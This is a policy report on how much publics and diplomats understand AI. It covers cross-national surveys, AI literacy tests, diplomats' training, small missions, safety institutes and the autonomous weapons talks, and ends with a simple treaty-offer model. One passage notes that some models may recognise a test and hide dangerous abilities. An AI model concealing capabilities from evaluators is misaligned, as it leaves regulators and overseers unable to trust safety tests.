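Governments take positions on AI on behalf of publics that know very different amounts about it. The main evidence comes from surveys, which measure four things that headlines often merge: whether people have heard of AI, whether they use it, whether they think they understand it, and whether they can answer factual questions about it correctly. The same person can score high on some of these and low on others. For example, a driver may follow an AI system's directions every day without knowing it uses AI, and someone who follows the news closely may think chatbots look up each answer in a database.

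Factual questions come closest to measuring AI literacy, which includes knowing what AI systems cannot do. International data from such questions are scarce, although they are plentiful for the other three measures.

### Who has heard of AI

The most careful cross-national survey of awareness of AI is by Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and is reported in *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025). Pew surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, by phone in 13 countries, face to face in ten and through an online panel in Australia. It surveyed another 5,023 adults in the United States in June. Pew told respondents that AI "is designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", such as recognising speech or pictures, and then asked whether they had heard or read a lot, a little or nothing at all about it.

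Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed, a median of 34 per cent of adults had heard a lot about AI, 47 per cent a little and 14 per cent nothing at all. The share who had heard a lot tends to be higher in richer countries, and its correlation with GDP per person is 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The share who had heard nothing at all was 21 per cent or less in all 16 high-income countries and 25 per cent or more in all nine middle-income ones. The table gives the results for nine of the 25 countries, as percentages of adults.

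| Country | Heard a lot | Heard nothing | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned | No answer on concern | Trust own country to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 53 | 11 | 28 | 16 | 1 | 41 |
| United States | 47 | 5 | 50 | 10 | 1 | 44 |
| Israel | 36 | 18 | 21 | 29 | 16 | 72 |
| Brazil | 22 | 30 | 48 | 10 | 5 | 36 |
| South Korea | 21 | 21 | 16 | 22 | 1 | 55 |
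| Indonesia | 18 | 43 | 32 | 14 | 5 | 74 |
| Nigeria | 17 | 32 | 24 | 20 | 20 | 46 |
| India | 14 | 35 | 19 | 16 | 26 | 89 |
| Kenya | 12 | 49 | 31 | 17 | 10 | 54 |

In almost every country, younger adults are more likely than older adults to have heard a lot about AI. In Greece, 68 per cent of adults under 35 had heard a lot, against 20 per cent of those aged 50 and over. In South Korea the figures were 52 and 6 per cent. The gap was much smaller in Kenya (14 and 7 per cent), where few people of any age had heard a lot. Greeks aged 50 and over were therefore more likely than Kenyans under 35 to have heard a lot about AI.

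In most of the countries, people with more education had also heard more about AI. Pew did not publish results by household income, so education is the closest available indicator of differences between richer and poorer people in the same country. Men had heard more than women in about half of the countries, with one of the largest gaps in Hungary (49 against 27 per cent). In every country, people who used the internet more had heard more about AI. In Poland, 68 per cent of people who are online almost constantly had heard a lot, compared with 26 per cent of everyone else.

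Hearing "a lot" about AI is a loose measure. Japan and South Korea are wealthy neighbours, and Pew surveyed both by phone, yet Japanese adults were two and a half times as likely to say they had heard a lot. The gap is smaller for people who had heard at least a little, at 89 per cent in Japan and 78 per cent in South Korea. South Koreans may set a higher bar for "a lot", or the Korean translation may be stronger. Pew's description of AI could also mislead people, because it mentioned recognising speech and pictures, the standard example before chatbots. Someone who knows ChatGPT by name might not connect it with the question.

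The survey also leaves out low-income countries, where awareness is probably lower still, and China, home to many of the leading AI companies. Its results are quickly becoming outdated. More than a billion people now use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), so many of those who had heard nothing about AI in early 2025 have probably heard something since.

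### Using AI and feeling that one understands it

The largest survey of AI use and self-rated understanding produced very different results. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66 per cent of people intentionally use AI regularly for personal, work or study purposes. About half said they do not feel they understand AI, or when and how it is used. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries from November 2024, according to the university's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*.

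Gillespie and colleagues also found that people in emerging economies report more AI training and literacy than people in advanced ones. Pew found the opposite for awareness at almost the same time. The surveys probably conflict largely because they reached people differently. The Melbourne team recruited respondents through online panels, which exclude people without an internet connection, and the Scientific Panel estimates that 25 per cent of the world's population is offline. A panel can come fairly close to the general population where almost everyone is online, but where many people are offline, its members will tend to be younger, more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. Pew interviewed people face to face in all nine of its middle-income countries, so it could reach people who had never been online.

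Selection may be only part of the explanation. Workers in emerging economies may really have taken more courses, and people in rich countries may be more modest about what they know. Someone who has watched one training video may feel well informed because few people around them have seen any. Researchers cannot separate these possibilities using self-ratings, because each person chooses their own standard of comparison.

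Ipsos, a market research company, has asked people about their understanding of AI every year since 2022. Its 2025 survey covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), over half said they had a good understanding of what AI is, and this self-reported literacy has stayed about the same over the years. That stability is suspicious because AI changed a great deal in the same period. The answers may reflect general confidence about technology more than knowledge of current systems. The set of countries surveyed has also changed from year to year, which makes any trend harder to identify.

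The 2026 edition of Stanford University's annual AI Index still used that 2025 survey. Most newer figures cover single countries. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that Pew surveyed 5,119 US adults for a report published in June 2026 and found that 49 per cent used chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) describes views of AI and the speed of its progress as tilting negative, even among younger adults, so greater use has not made Americans more favourable.

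Using AI also does not reliably teach people how far to trust it. The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* reports that the Melbourne survey found that 66 per cent rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy and 56 per cent are making mistakes in their work because of AI. The Scientific Panel describes a randomised experiment from 2025 in which nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye practised mathematics. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than students without AI, but underperformed in a later assessment. The Panel calls this an "illusion of competence". The students were learning mathematics, not learning about AI, but the same illusion could lead people to overstate in surveys how well they understand a tool they use often.

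### Tests with right answers

Most research on AI literacy has not tested what people know. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (2026) compared teachers' ratings of themselves with their answers on a test. The teachers rated themselves on 15 statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and then answered 25 multiple-choice questions set in realistic classroom situations. Both parts covered knowing about AI, using it, evaluating it and its ethics. The main result was a misalignment between the two measures.

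The self-rating statements help explain why. One was "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices", which a confident person will accept whether or not it is true. Another was "I am always cautious about the misuse of AI technology", which describes a virtue rather than knowledge, and few teachers would want to deny it. If cultures differ in how willing people are to praise themselves, country comparisons based on such statements will partly reflect that difference.

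*Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) introduced a test for German speakers that includes questions on generative AI. People with a background in computer science scored significantly higher, which is some evidence that the test measures knowledge of AI. Men scored higher than women. The test's developers consider their mixed sample suitable for comparing groups within the population, but the test covers only one language.

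Few studies test knowledge of AI in several countries, and those that do are narrow. The clearest example is *A multinational assessment of AI literacy among university students* (Hornberger, Bewersdorff and colleagues, 2025), which tested students in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. It used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each person's ability together. The method can also show whether a question is unusually hard in one language, which may point to a bad translation. But university students don't represent the general public well even in these three rich countries, and their scores don't show how much people in Kenya or Indonesia understand.

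Claims that one nation understands AI better than another are based almost entirely on what people say about their own understanding. A worldwide test would be hard to write because it would need to be fair both to someone who uses a chatbot in an office and to someone who encounters AI only when a lender scores their loan application. Its questions would also go out of date, since a correct answer in 2024 about what AI cannot do may be wrong now.

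### Understanding, worry and trust

Pew also asked how the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel. A median of 34 per cent were more concerned than excited, 42 per cent were equally concerned and excited, and 16 per cent were more excited than concerned. Awareness of AI relates to these feelings in one way among individuals and in the opposite way among countries.

Within many countries, people who have heard a lot about AI are more excited about it than people who have heard less. In South Korea, 39 per cent of those who had heard a lot were more excited than concerned, against 19 per cent of those who had heard a little. Between countries, the pattern tends to reverse. Americans, Italians, Australians and Canadians have heard more than most and are among the most worried, while Indians, Nigerians and Turks have heard less and worry less. Brazil is an exception, with low awareness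 and high concern. National averages therefore cannot show how learning more would change a particular person's opinion.

Even within countries, greater knowledge may not bring greater enthusiasm. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) used cross-country data and six further studies to show that people who know less about AI are typically more open to using it. People in four initial surveys had expected the opposite. Those with lower literacy were more likely to see AI as magical, whereas differences in how capable or ethical people think AI is, or in how much they fear its impact on humanity, did not explain the link.

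This does not contradict Pew's result, because having heard a lot about AI is different from knowing how it works. A person can be excited by what they have heard about AI and become less so once they understand it. The finding may not apply to every kind of AI, though. The third of the six studies recorded how often people used five types of AI tool, and its public data show no significant link between literacy and the use of text tools after controlling for age and other demographic differences. This is a large exception because chatbots are now the most familiar form of AI.

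Trust in regulators seems to depend even less on knowledge of AI. In India, 93 per cent of adults gave a view on whether their country would regulate AI effectively, and 89 per cent trusted it to do so. Yet 35 per cent said they had heard nothing about AI, and another 19 per cent did not answer that question. At least 28 per cent of Indian adults therefore gave a view on the regulation of something they said they had heard nothing about. They were probably expressing confidence in their government rather than an opinion about AI policy.

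Political loyalties affect the answers in richer countries too. In the United States, 54 per cent of Republicans and Republican leaners trusted their country to regulate AI, against 36 per cent of Democrats and Democratic leaners. In Türkiye, 57 per cent of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12 per cent of those with an unfavourable view.

Some publics trust foreign powers more than their own governments. In Nigeria, 79 per cent of people surveyed by Pew trusted the United States to regulate AI and 79 per cent trusted China, while 46 per cent trusted Nigeria. In Japan, 7 per cent trusted China. Across the countries surveyed, a median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China, so the two governments with the most direct power over frontier developers were the least trusted of the three.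 Pew did not ask about the UN, the forum with the widest membership, so it is unclear how much the public would trust it.

Jersey Finance's *Global Study* reports that 70 per cent of respondents in the Melbourne study believed AI regulation is needed, and 43 per cent considered the current rules adequate. People can want rules without trusting those who would write them. The Next Web reports that 67 per cent of Americans in Pew's 2026 survey distrusted the government to regulate AI, and 59 per cent distrusted companies.

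Jersey Finance also reports that only 46 per cent are willing to trust AI systems and says that this "correlates with low levels of AI literacy". Its evidence is that only 39 per cent have had any AI training, but two low global percentages do not show a correlation, and people can have training without knowing much about AI or know about it without training. If people who rate their own literacy higher do trust AI more, confidence could explain both answers. Tully and colleagues' result is a reason to doubt that better understanding would raise trust.

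### Optimism in lower-income countries

In all nine middle-income countries Pew surveyed, more people were mainly concerned about AI than mainly excited. The reverse was true only in Israel and South Korea, which are both rich. These figures support only a weaker version of the idea, sometimes expressed by diplomats, that the Global South is more hopeful about AI than the rich world. That idea is close to the contrast between fear of "misuse" and fear of "missed use".

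People in several middle-income countries are less worried about AI, though some of the difference comes from people who did not answer. In India 26 per cent gave no answer, as did 20 per cent in both Nigeria and Türkiye. Among Indians who answered, about 26 per cent were mainly concerned, still half the American share. But in Latin America, Brazilians were nearly as worried as Americans, and Argentines were as worried as the British.

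People in some countries could be less worried about AI partly because they know less about it. *The Less People Know About AI, the More They Like It*, an article in The Conversation by Tully and colleagues, reports that the link between low literacy and openness to AI also appears in Ipsos data from 27 countries. But countries where people know less about AI also differ in income, age and politics, any of which could produce the same pattern. Knowledge, at least as measured by awareness, cannot be the whole explanation. Similar shares of people in Mexico and Nigeria had heard a lot about AI (19 and 17 per cent), but 35 per cent of Mexicans were mainly concerned about it, compared with 24 per cent of Nigerians.

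People's experience of AI also differs between countries. The Scientific Panel cites an International Monetary Fund analysis that found fewer jobs in emerging and developing economies are exposed to AI, so people there may have less reason to fear for their work. AI has also given some people access to services that would otherwise be scarce. In India, it has helped to screen over 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, a cause of blindness, through an existing network that could offer treatment. But the Panel also notes that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little digital text than in English, which should make people more cautious. Many people have not yet used AI in their own language, and some of the optimism may fade when they do.

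People may also need different things from AI. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* concludes that excitement "seems tied to economic outlooks". On average across the 30 countries surveyed, 52 per cent of people were excited about products and services that use AI, and 53 per cent said that AI makes them nervous. Someone who expects AI to bring growth to a poor country can reasonably accept more risk than someone in a rich country who expects to lose a good job to it, even if both have the same facts.

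The surveys do not show how much each explanation contributes. Finding out would require testing people's knowledge of AI and asking the same people about their use of it and their economic expectations, in countries at several income levels. The explanation that people have different needs is most plausible for countries such as Nigeria, where the people who have heard about AI are the ones most able to benefit from it. Even so, low awareness makes it hard to treat national averages as settled opinion. In Kenya, 91 per cent of respondents said how they felt about AI in daily life, though only 48 per cent had heard even a little about it. Their answers could change considerably as AI becomes more familiar.

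### What literacy programmes leave out

The usual response to low understanding is to teach people about AI, and governments promised to promote AI literacy in the Global Digital Compact. The Scientific Panel supports the aim. It warns that without such knowledge people may ignore helpful systems, trust unreliable ones too much, or use a general chatbot where a specialised tool would be safer. But it also makes four criticisms of the existing frameworks, the documents that set out what people should learn:

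- They are narrow. They concentrate on technical aspects and on how to operate AI, and leave out the critical knowledge that people need to use it safely, effectively and ethically.
- Few researchers have evaluated them with independent and robust methods. Experience with digital literacy programmes suggests that teaching should suit people's age, education and culture.
- Literacy should complement the responsibility of developers, safeguards in institutions and regulation, and should not replace them. People also find it easier to understand systems that companies have designed to be explainable.
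- Few schools, training programmes and professional courses have adopted AI literacy in ways that are practical, sustainable, inclusive and able to reach large numbers of people.

The criticism about culture complicates international comparison. If Kenyan farmers and German office workers need to know different things about AI, a single test will rank one group too low. Tests adapted to each place would be fairer, but their scores would be harder to compare. A workable compromise might be a short set of common questions, for example on whether people know that a fluent answer can be false, plus local questions.

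The third criticism matters most for policy. Hardly anyone can tell by using a model whether its developer tested it properly. The Panel says most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models. Teaching the public to be careful cannot make up for this lack of expertise, and it can shift the blame for a faulty product to its users.

A deeper objection is that calling the public illiterate treats disagreement as ignorance. Scholars of science communication call this the deficit model, the belief that people oppose a technology because they lack facts and will accept it once experts explain it. The survey evidence gives the model little support. Worry is common in several of the countries where people have heard the most about AI, and Tully and colleagues found that people who know more about AI are less open to it. If ignorance distorts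 opinion, it may produce unjustified enthusiasm as often as fear.

Many questions about AI also have no correct answer to teach. Whether police should scan faces in a crowd depends on how people value privacy and safety, and a person who knows exactly how the cameras work can still object. Experts disagree too. At the Security Council in September, Bengio and the White House science adviser drew opposite conclusions about how cautious governments should be, and nobody would attribute that to a lack of AI literacy. When a survey counts caution as knowledge, as the teachers' survey did with its statement about misuse, the scores partly reflect the values of the people who wrote it.

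The objection goes too far if it treats every opinion as equally informed. Some mistakes about AI are plainly factual and can injure people. The Panel reports that machine translation into or from Tigrinya, a language with 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A nurse who does not know that such errors happen is missing a fact, whatever her values. A fair survey would test whether people know that such errors occur and ask separately what risks they would accept. Citizens who hear balanced evidence sometimes change their minds, but the purpose of informing them is to let them reach their own view, which may well be more critical than the one they started with.

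## How well prepared are diplomats to negotiate on AI?

Diplomats are better educated than most people who answer public surveys, so national averages are a poor guide to what they know about AI. The few studies of diplomats mostly cover how they use AI tools at work rather than how well they understand the technology.

*AI literacy for diplomats*, the Geneva Graduate Institute's announcement of a conference on how to teach the subject, defines AI literacy to include ethical issues and the ability to work effectively with AI. This definition would apply equally well to nurses or teachers. Diplomats need more because they train as generalists but have to follow and influence increasingly technical negotiations. In an interview for UN Geneva's *AI x Multilateralism*, the Institute's Jérôme Duberry argues that they need to understand both the technology and its effects on society.

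### What a delegate needs to know

A delegate needs a rough idea of what current models can do, mainly to tell whether a claim describes the present or predicts the future. This knowledge dates quickly. In its report for the United Nations, the Scientific Panel says that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. It also cites a study which found that the length of software tasks leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, systems would be able to complete tasks 11 to 64 times as long by the end of a two-year negotiation. A treaty that defined dangerous models by their abilities at the start of talks would be out of date by the time talks ended. Progress is also uneven, so a high score in mathematics does not show that a system will work well in a clinic or in another language.

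Many proposed rules would make companies test their models, and a delegate should know why such tests can fail. The questions and answers may have been in a model's training data. The best models now get nearly full marks on many tests, so the scores no longer distinguish a very capable model from an even better one. Some models can recognise a test and might then hide a dangerous ability, either on someone's instructions or on their own. Methods for testing AI agents are still underdeveloped. A low score on a test for dangerous abilities is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks them.

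Researchers can keep their test questions private, set practical tasks in changing environments, look inside the model for signs of dishonesty, and monitor it after release. Practical tasks cost more to build than a quiz. According to the Panel, companies largely design the tests of their own models, and government experts mainly receive the results that companies choose to share. This is an information asymmetry, meaning that one party to a decision knows much more about its subject than another.

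Limits on computing power depend on a few suppliers. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the chips, and Nvidia in the United States designs those used for AI. Each has at least 80 per cent of its market. In 2025, the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15 per cent. Most governments negotiating on chips would therefore be asking others to act.

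A developer's control over access to a model depends on how it releases the model. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can cut off a user or a whole country. If it releases the weights, anyone can download them, and the company cannot take them back, see how people use the model, or stop them from training away its safeguards. A clause that requires developers to withdraw a dangerous model would therefore work for closed models but would achieve little once people had downloaded an open one. Open models also let countries that do not build their own keep sensitive data at home and use a model that no foreign company or government can switch off.

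Delegates also need to know which promises other states can check. Leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but they set the thresholds themselves, and no outsider verifies them against a common standard. Chips are easier to count than software because they are physical objects made in very few factories. However, an inspector in a data centre cannot tell by looking at the chips whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

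Specialists can handle much of this. A reasonable division of labour would look like this:

| Subject | What the delegate should be able to do | What specialists can do |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities of models | Ask how recent a claim is and what evidence supports it | Measure abilities and follow the research |
| Tests | Ask who ran a test and whether the model could have recognised it | Design tests and interpret the results |
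| Limits on chips and models | Know which states and companies would have to act | Propose technical thresholds |
| Verification | Notice a promise that nobody could check | Work out what inspectors would need to see |

Diplomats have to settle some questions that look technical. At a meeting of ambassadors and experts in February 2026, summarised in the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), participants named the lack of shared definitions of "harm", safety thresholds and evaluation methods as a major gap. A specialist can estimate how much a model would help an attacker, but governments have to decide how much help is acceptable. The participants also thought policymakers needed clear priorities more than exhaustive technical detail.

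### How foreign ministries prepare generalists

Diplomats already routinely rely on specialists. *Ministries of Foreign Affairs and Science Diplomacy Training* (Ruffini and Bonnafous-Boucher, 2025) draws on accounts from 22 people in 12 countries and the European Commission of how their institutions prepare diplomats for scientific subjects. These countries treat career diplomats as generalists. India sends technical experts, negotiators and officials to talks as a team. Britain briefs its diplomats beforehand and may add its Chief Scientific Adviser or a science attaché. An American respondent said that career diplomats were not the deepest experts on a subject, but "we're versatile and we know how to negotiate".

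The scientific part of a new diplomat's training is usually short. It takes about ten days out of six months in India and about one day out of three or four months in the United States. It takes up 10 to 20 per cent of the first year in Switzerland, while Canada makes no specific effort to raise awareness of science before a posting. These figures cover all of science and technology, and ministries often cover AI in a lecture within a broader course, so the time spent on AI is unknown. When asked whether training was sufficient, nine people said no, three said yes and ten did not answer.

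The 12 countries surveyed are Austria, Brazil, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, the Netherlands, Romania, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. All have universities and technical ministries that can supply experts, and none is a small island state or an African country. Generalist diplomats need less training when a specialist can join them in negotiations, so the survey probably covers countries where relying on generalists works best.

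### What diplomats say about themselves

*Leveraging AI in Diplomacy* (Mamakou, Markantoni and Kargas, 2025) reports the most detailed survey of individual diplomats, an emailed questionnaire that received 39 responses. The respondents ranged from ambassadors to trainees and included consultants and think-tank staff, so some were not strictly diplomats. Rating their own skills from 1 to 5, they generally gave themselves high marks for office software and middling, more varied ones for AI tools such as ChatGPT.

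About 61 per cent of respondents used AI tools at least weekly. When asked what support they needed, 63 per cent chose training on basic AI concepts, the most popular answer. Even if the sample had been random, the true share wanting this training could easily be 15 percentage points higher or lower. The overlap between the two groups is more informative, because at least eight people must have used AI every week and still wanted to learn the basics. Only 21 per cent asked for training with negotiation simulators.

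Mamakou and colleagues studied how AI could help diplomats with tasks such as translating documents and drafting speeches. They did not ask whether respondents could explain why a safety test fails or judge a proposal on chips. A survey by Claude Bruderlein of Harvard also concerns the use of AI. He expects a large majority of diplomats to use it by 2027. The Geneva Graduate Institute's *AI in Diplomacy* (2026) reports his findings without giving a sample size.

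*Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks* (Ebner, Jamal et al., 2026), a student research project in Geneva, surveyed and interviewed experts who work on AI governance. They named lack of technical knowledge as one of four main barriers to acting before harm occurs. Better-informed diplomats would still face the other three: low political priority, missing legal authority and conflicting interests.

### One diplomat, many subjects

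The best evidence on small missions comes from *Diplomacy in the AI Era*, a master's thesis (Foloppe, 2025). It defines a small delegation as a permanent mission in Geneva with five or fewer diplomats. Delegation size does not always follow country size. Qatar had 11 diplomats there, while the Central African Republic, a much larger country, had four. Foloppe interviewed six diplomats, from Andorra, Barbados, the Central African Republic, Latvia, Malta and Nauru, two officials of organisations that support small delegations, and a Harvard professor.

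Each diplomat covers several subjects, and meetings on them often take place at the same time in different organisations. AI makes this harder because it spans several portfolios. Autonomous weapons belong to disarmament, technical standards to telecommunications and face recognition to human rights, so in a mission of four, three people may each follow part of the subject while nobody follows all of it.

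The diplomats therefore choose between meetings, and they told Foloppe that they put national priorities first and general discussions ahead of technical ones. This makes sense for a mission that wants its country's voice heard, but on AI it means missing the meetings where specialists explain tests and thresholds. It also keeps the diplomats from building expertise, which makes the next technical meeting harder to follow. Overstretched diplomats also have little time to write reports for their capitals. To cope, missions share notes on meetings that others missed and join coalitions, though coalitions can oblige them to defend positions that are not quite their own.

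Some diplomats also ask a chatbot. The diplomat from the Central African Republic thought AI was useful in simpler negotiations, where diplomats can check its answers. The diplomat from Barbados found it particularly useful for being better informed in technical talks. The first diplomat's caution is sound, since a delegate who cannot judge an answer may repeat a mistake in the country's name. But a delegate with no expert to call may have no better source. Seven of the nine interviewees thought AI would not reduce the imbalance of power between delegations, because large ones can use it too and have more money to exploit it.

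Foloppe also asked everyone he interviewed to define AI. He summarizes Andorra's answer as an ever-growing encyclopedia that gives instant answers, and Nauru's as self-thinking software. Such evidence of how diplomats picture the technology is rare, though an improvised answer in an interview is a poor test of knowledge. The encyclopedia comparison could mislead a negotiator, because a language model's fluent answer can be false. A primer for diplomats by Harvard's Belfer Center instead separates systems that classify or predict, such as a bank's fraud detector, from those that generate new text or images.

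The thesis has other limits. Only about a fifth of the missions that Foloppe approached agreed to talk, and several that refused said they were too busy. The interviews may therefore leave out the most overstretched missions and understate the problem. He did not interview any large missions for comparison, and most of his questions were about AI as a tool for negotiators.

### Behind the delegate

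Delegates usually speak on instructions from their capital, so what officials there know about AI matters as much as what the delegates know. Small missions rely heavily on colleagues in their ministries, but time differences make this difficult. Officials in Barbados cannot help during morning negotiations in Geneva because it is still night at home, and officials in Nauru cannot help in the afternoon for the same reason.

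Officials negotiating on AI may have no specialist to consult. According to the Scientific Panel, most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models or take a meaningful part in governing them. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, and most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand rapid changes in the field and adapt their rules. One likely reason is that the expertise is concentrated in private firms and in the United States and China. Private firms produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, and only 13 of the 107 models came from institutions outside those two countries.

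A well-staffed delegation can draw on a national AI safety or security institute, a public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Institute staff can critically assess a developer's safety claims and brief negotiators before a meeting. An international network of these institutes has ten members, according to the British institute, AISI (2026): Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, planned in its mission statement to align members' research, testing and guidance. It has since adopted a longer name that emphasises measurement and evaluation, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

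The network covers 35 of the 193 UN member states, counting all 27 EU countries, which the EU represents as a single member. Kenya is the only African member, and there are no Latin American members. Among the six countries whose diplomats Foloppe interviewed, Latvia and Malta can turn to the EU, while the other four have no institute in the network. Some countries outside it may have similar bodies, so 35 is a minimum. But the EU's membership does not give each of its governments its own team.

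Even a government with an institute needs the developer's cooperation to examine a closed model thoroughly, and it can also lose expertise elsewhere in government. When Ruffini and Bonnafous-Boucher did their survey, the US State Department had six programmes that brought in scientists for a year or two, the largest with about 40 at a time. The department has since lost many experienced diplomats. Their union estimates that the senior ranks shrank from about 1,200 in January 2025 to 725 in October 2026 (CBS News, *Shrinking of diplomatic ranks has weakened U.S. overseas influence, report says*, 2026). The union says the service lost expertise because of the cuts, while the State Department says its changes have made diplomacy more effective.

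Countries without an institute can draw on outside expertise. The Panel suggests building regional institutes as well as national ones, and lending technical staff to regulators. Some organisations brief missions directly. The Simon Institute, for example, has given diplomats live demonstrations of AI, according to Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*. In climate talks, small delegations have filled their teams with outside consultants and campaigners, whom one scholar called "mercenary negotiators".

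Companies know the most about frontier models, and Ebner and colleagues recommend that they send people who develop the models instead of policy staff. But the experts in their survey rated companies the least trustworthy participants in AI governance, largely because of their profit motive and lack of transparency. The experts rated academics and civil society organisations the most trustworthy, although these groups need a developer's permission to look inside its closed models.

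## How does uneven understanding change a negotiation?

A well-informed delegation usually comes from a country that also has more money and influence, so it is hard to isolate the effect of its knowledge. The fullest record comes from the talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Governments argued over one draft for more than two years, and the UN publishes machine-generated transcripts, which contain errors. Uneven understanding could affect who shapes a text, whose facts governments rely on, whom they trust, how they read what they sign, and what their publics will accept.

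### Who writes the draft

Whoever drafts a text decides what everyone else discusses. In the CCW's group of government experts, the drafter was the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who introduced a "rolling text" in 2024. In the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, he describes assembling the text from states' proposals and refining it over two and a half years. The consensus rule let any party block a sentence, but a delegation has to see that a sentence matters before it can object.

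One word in a definition can matter a great deal. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) describes such a system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The group also considered defining them by purpose or primary function. According to a UN transcript, In den Bosch stated for the record on the group's last day that it had not adopted those proposals and that only a system's capability counts.

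A drone might normally wait for an officer to approve each strike but have a software setting that skips the approval. If the rules define autonomous weapons by their intended purpose, the manufacturer could argue that it built the drone for supervised use and that the rules do not apply. If the rules define them by capability, the drone is covered. A delegate who does not know that a setting can remove the approval step might treat the two wordings as equivalent.

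In den Bosch also had to explain that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation they have seen. If they give the system only a category of targets and it decides which objects to attack, the system still counts as an autonomous weapon. Much modern targeting software is close to this line, so where it is drawn matters a good deal to armies that buy such software.

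Few states took a large part in these exchanges. Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, published its count of speakers in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). At the March 2026 session, 49 countries spoke, and five of them (Russia, Austria, Pakistan, the United States and Brazil) spoke ten times or more. By the last morning of the September session, 53 states had made national statements. The convention has 128 parties, so at least 75 had made none.

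Silence does not prove a lack of understanding. The African Group spoke for its members, and some governments may have been content with the draft or had little interest in it. The *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain* from Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, says that many states lack the resources or technical expertise to participate meaningfully. A lack of understanding therefore plausibly kept some of the 75 quiet, but nobody has counted how many.

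Preparation probably matters most near the end, when there is little time to ask for help. The UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the Thursday of the final week, records that In den Bosch announced a revised draft in the morning and asked for first reactions at 12.30. He moved the paragraphs on the human role to an informal session that evening. A delegation with its own military lawyer could have worked through the changes in that time, but a diplomat covering several subjects alone would have struggled. A week later, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental.

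### Facts from rivals and companies

The states that build autonomous weapons know the most about how they perform, and they would also give up the most under a ban. Russia told the September preparatory meeting that these weapons have big advantages and can significantly reduce harm from the point of view of international humanitarian law, the body of law that protects civilians in war. More precise weapons might well reduce harm, but a government that has never tested an autonomous weapon has to accept or reject Russia's claim without being able to check it.

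Some states want to keep the imbalance in understanding. Türkiye, a major exporter of armed drones, asked the group to record its view that nothing in the final report requires states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. States have ordinary commercial and military reasons to withhold this information, but doing so leaves everyone else dependent on what the makers choose to tell them. The United States proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply humanitarian law to these weapons, which would help, although each state would choose what to reveal. Even after weapons are used in combat, public information does not always establish how far humans were involved in a particular attack, as Anews points out.

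With civilian AI, governments depend on the test results that companies choose to share. Companies do not always reassure governments, as the warnings to the Security Council in September showed, but they can still be selective about what they share. It is hard to find a clear case of a government accepting a bad clause on AI because a company or rival misled it. Such a case might never become public, since neither side would gain by admitting it. The effect on negotiations is therefore plausible but undocumented.

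### An offer that a state cannot judge

A government that cannot check the facts may also refuse a good agreement. A simple example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose a state receives a treaty offer that is either sound or harmful, with equal chance. Signing a sound treaty is worth +4 to the state, signing a harmful one is worth −6, and refusing is worth 0. Without advice, the average value of signing is

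½ × 4 + ½ × (−6) = −1

so the state refuses. It avoids every harmful treaty and also loses every sound one.

If the state now has its own adviser, who is right 80 per cent of the time about both sound and harmful treaties, then out of 100 offers, half of them sound, the adviser approves 40 sound treaties and 10 harmful ones. Signing all 50 gains the state 40 × 4 and loses it 10 × 6, a total of +100, or +2 per treaty. Only one in five of the treaties the adviser rejects is sound, so signing one is worth −4 on average and the state refuses.

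If an adviser is right with probability *p*, signing after a favourable report has an expected value of 4*p* − 6(1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 6. This is positive only when *p* is above 60 per cent.

| How often the adviser is right | Value of signing after a favourable report | Average value per offer if the state makes the best use of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 | 0 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | +1 | +0.5 |
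| 80% | +2 | +1 |
| 100% | +4 | +2 |

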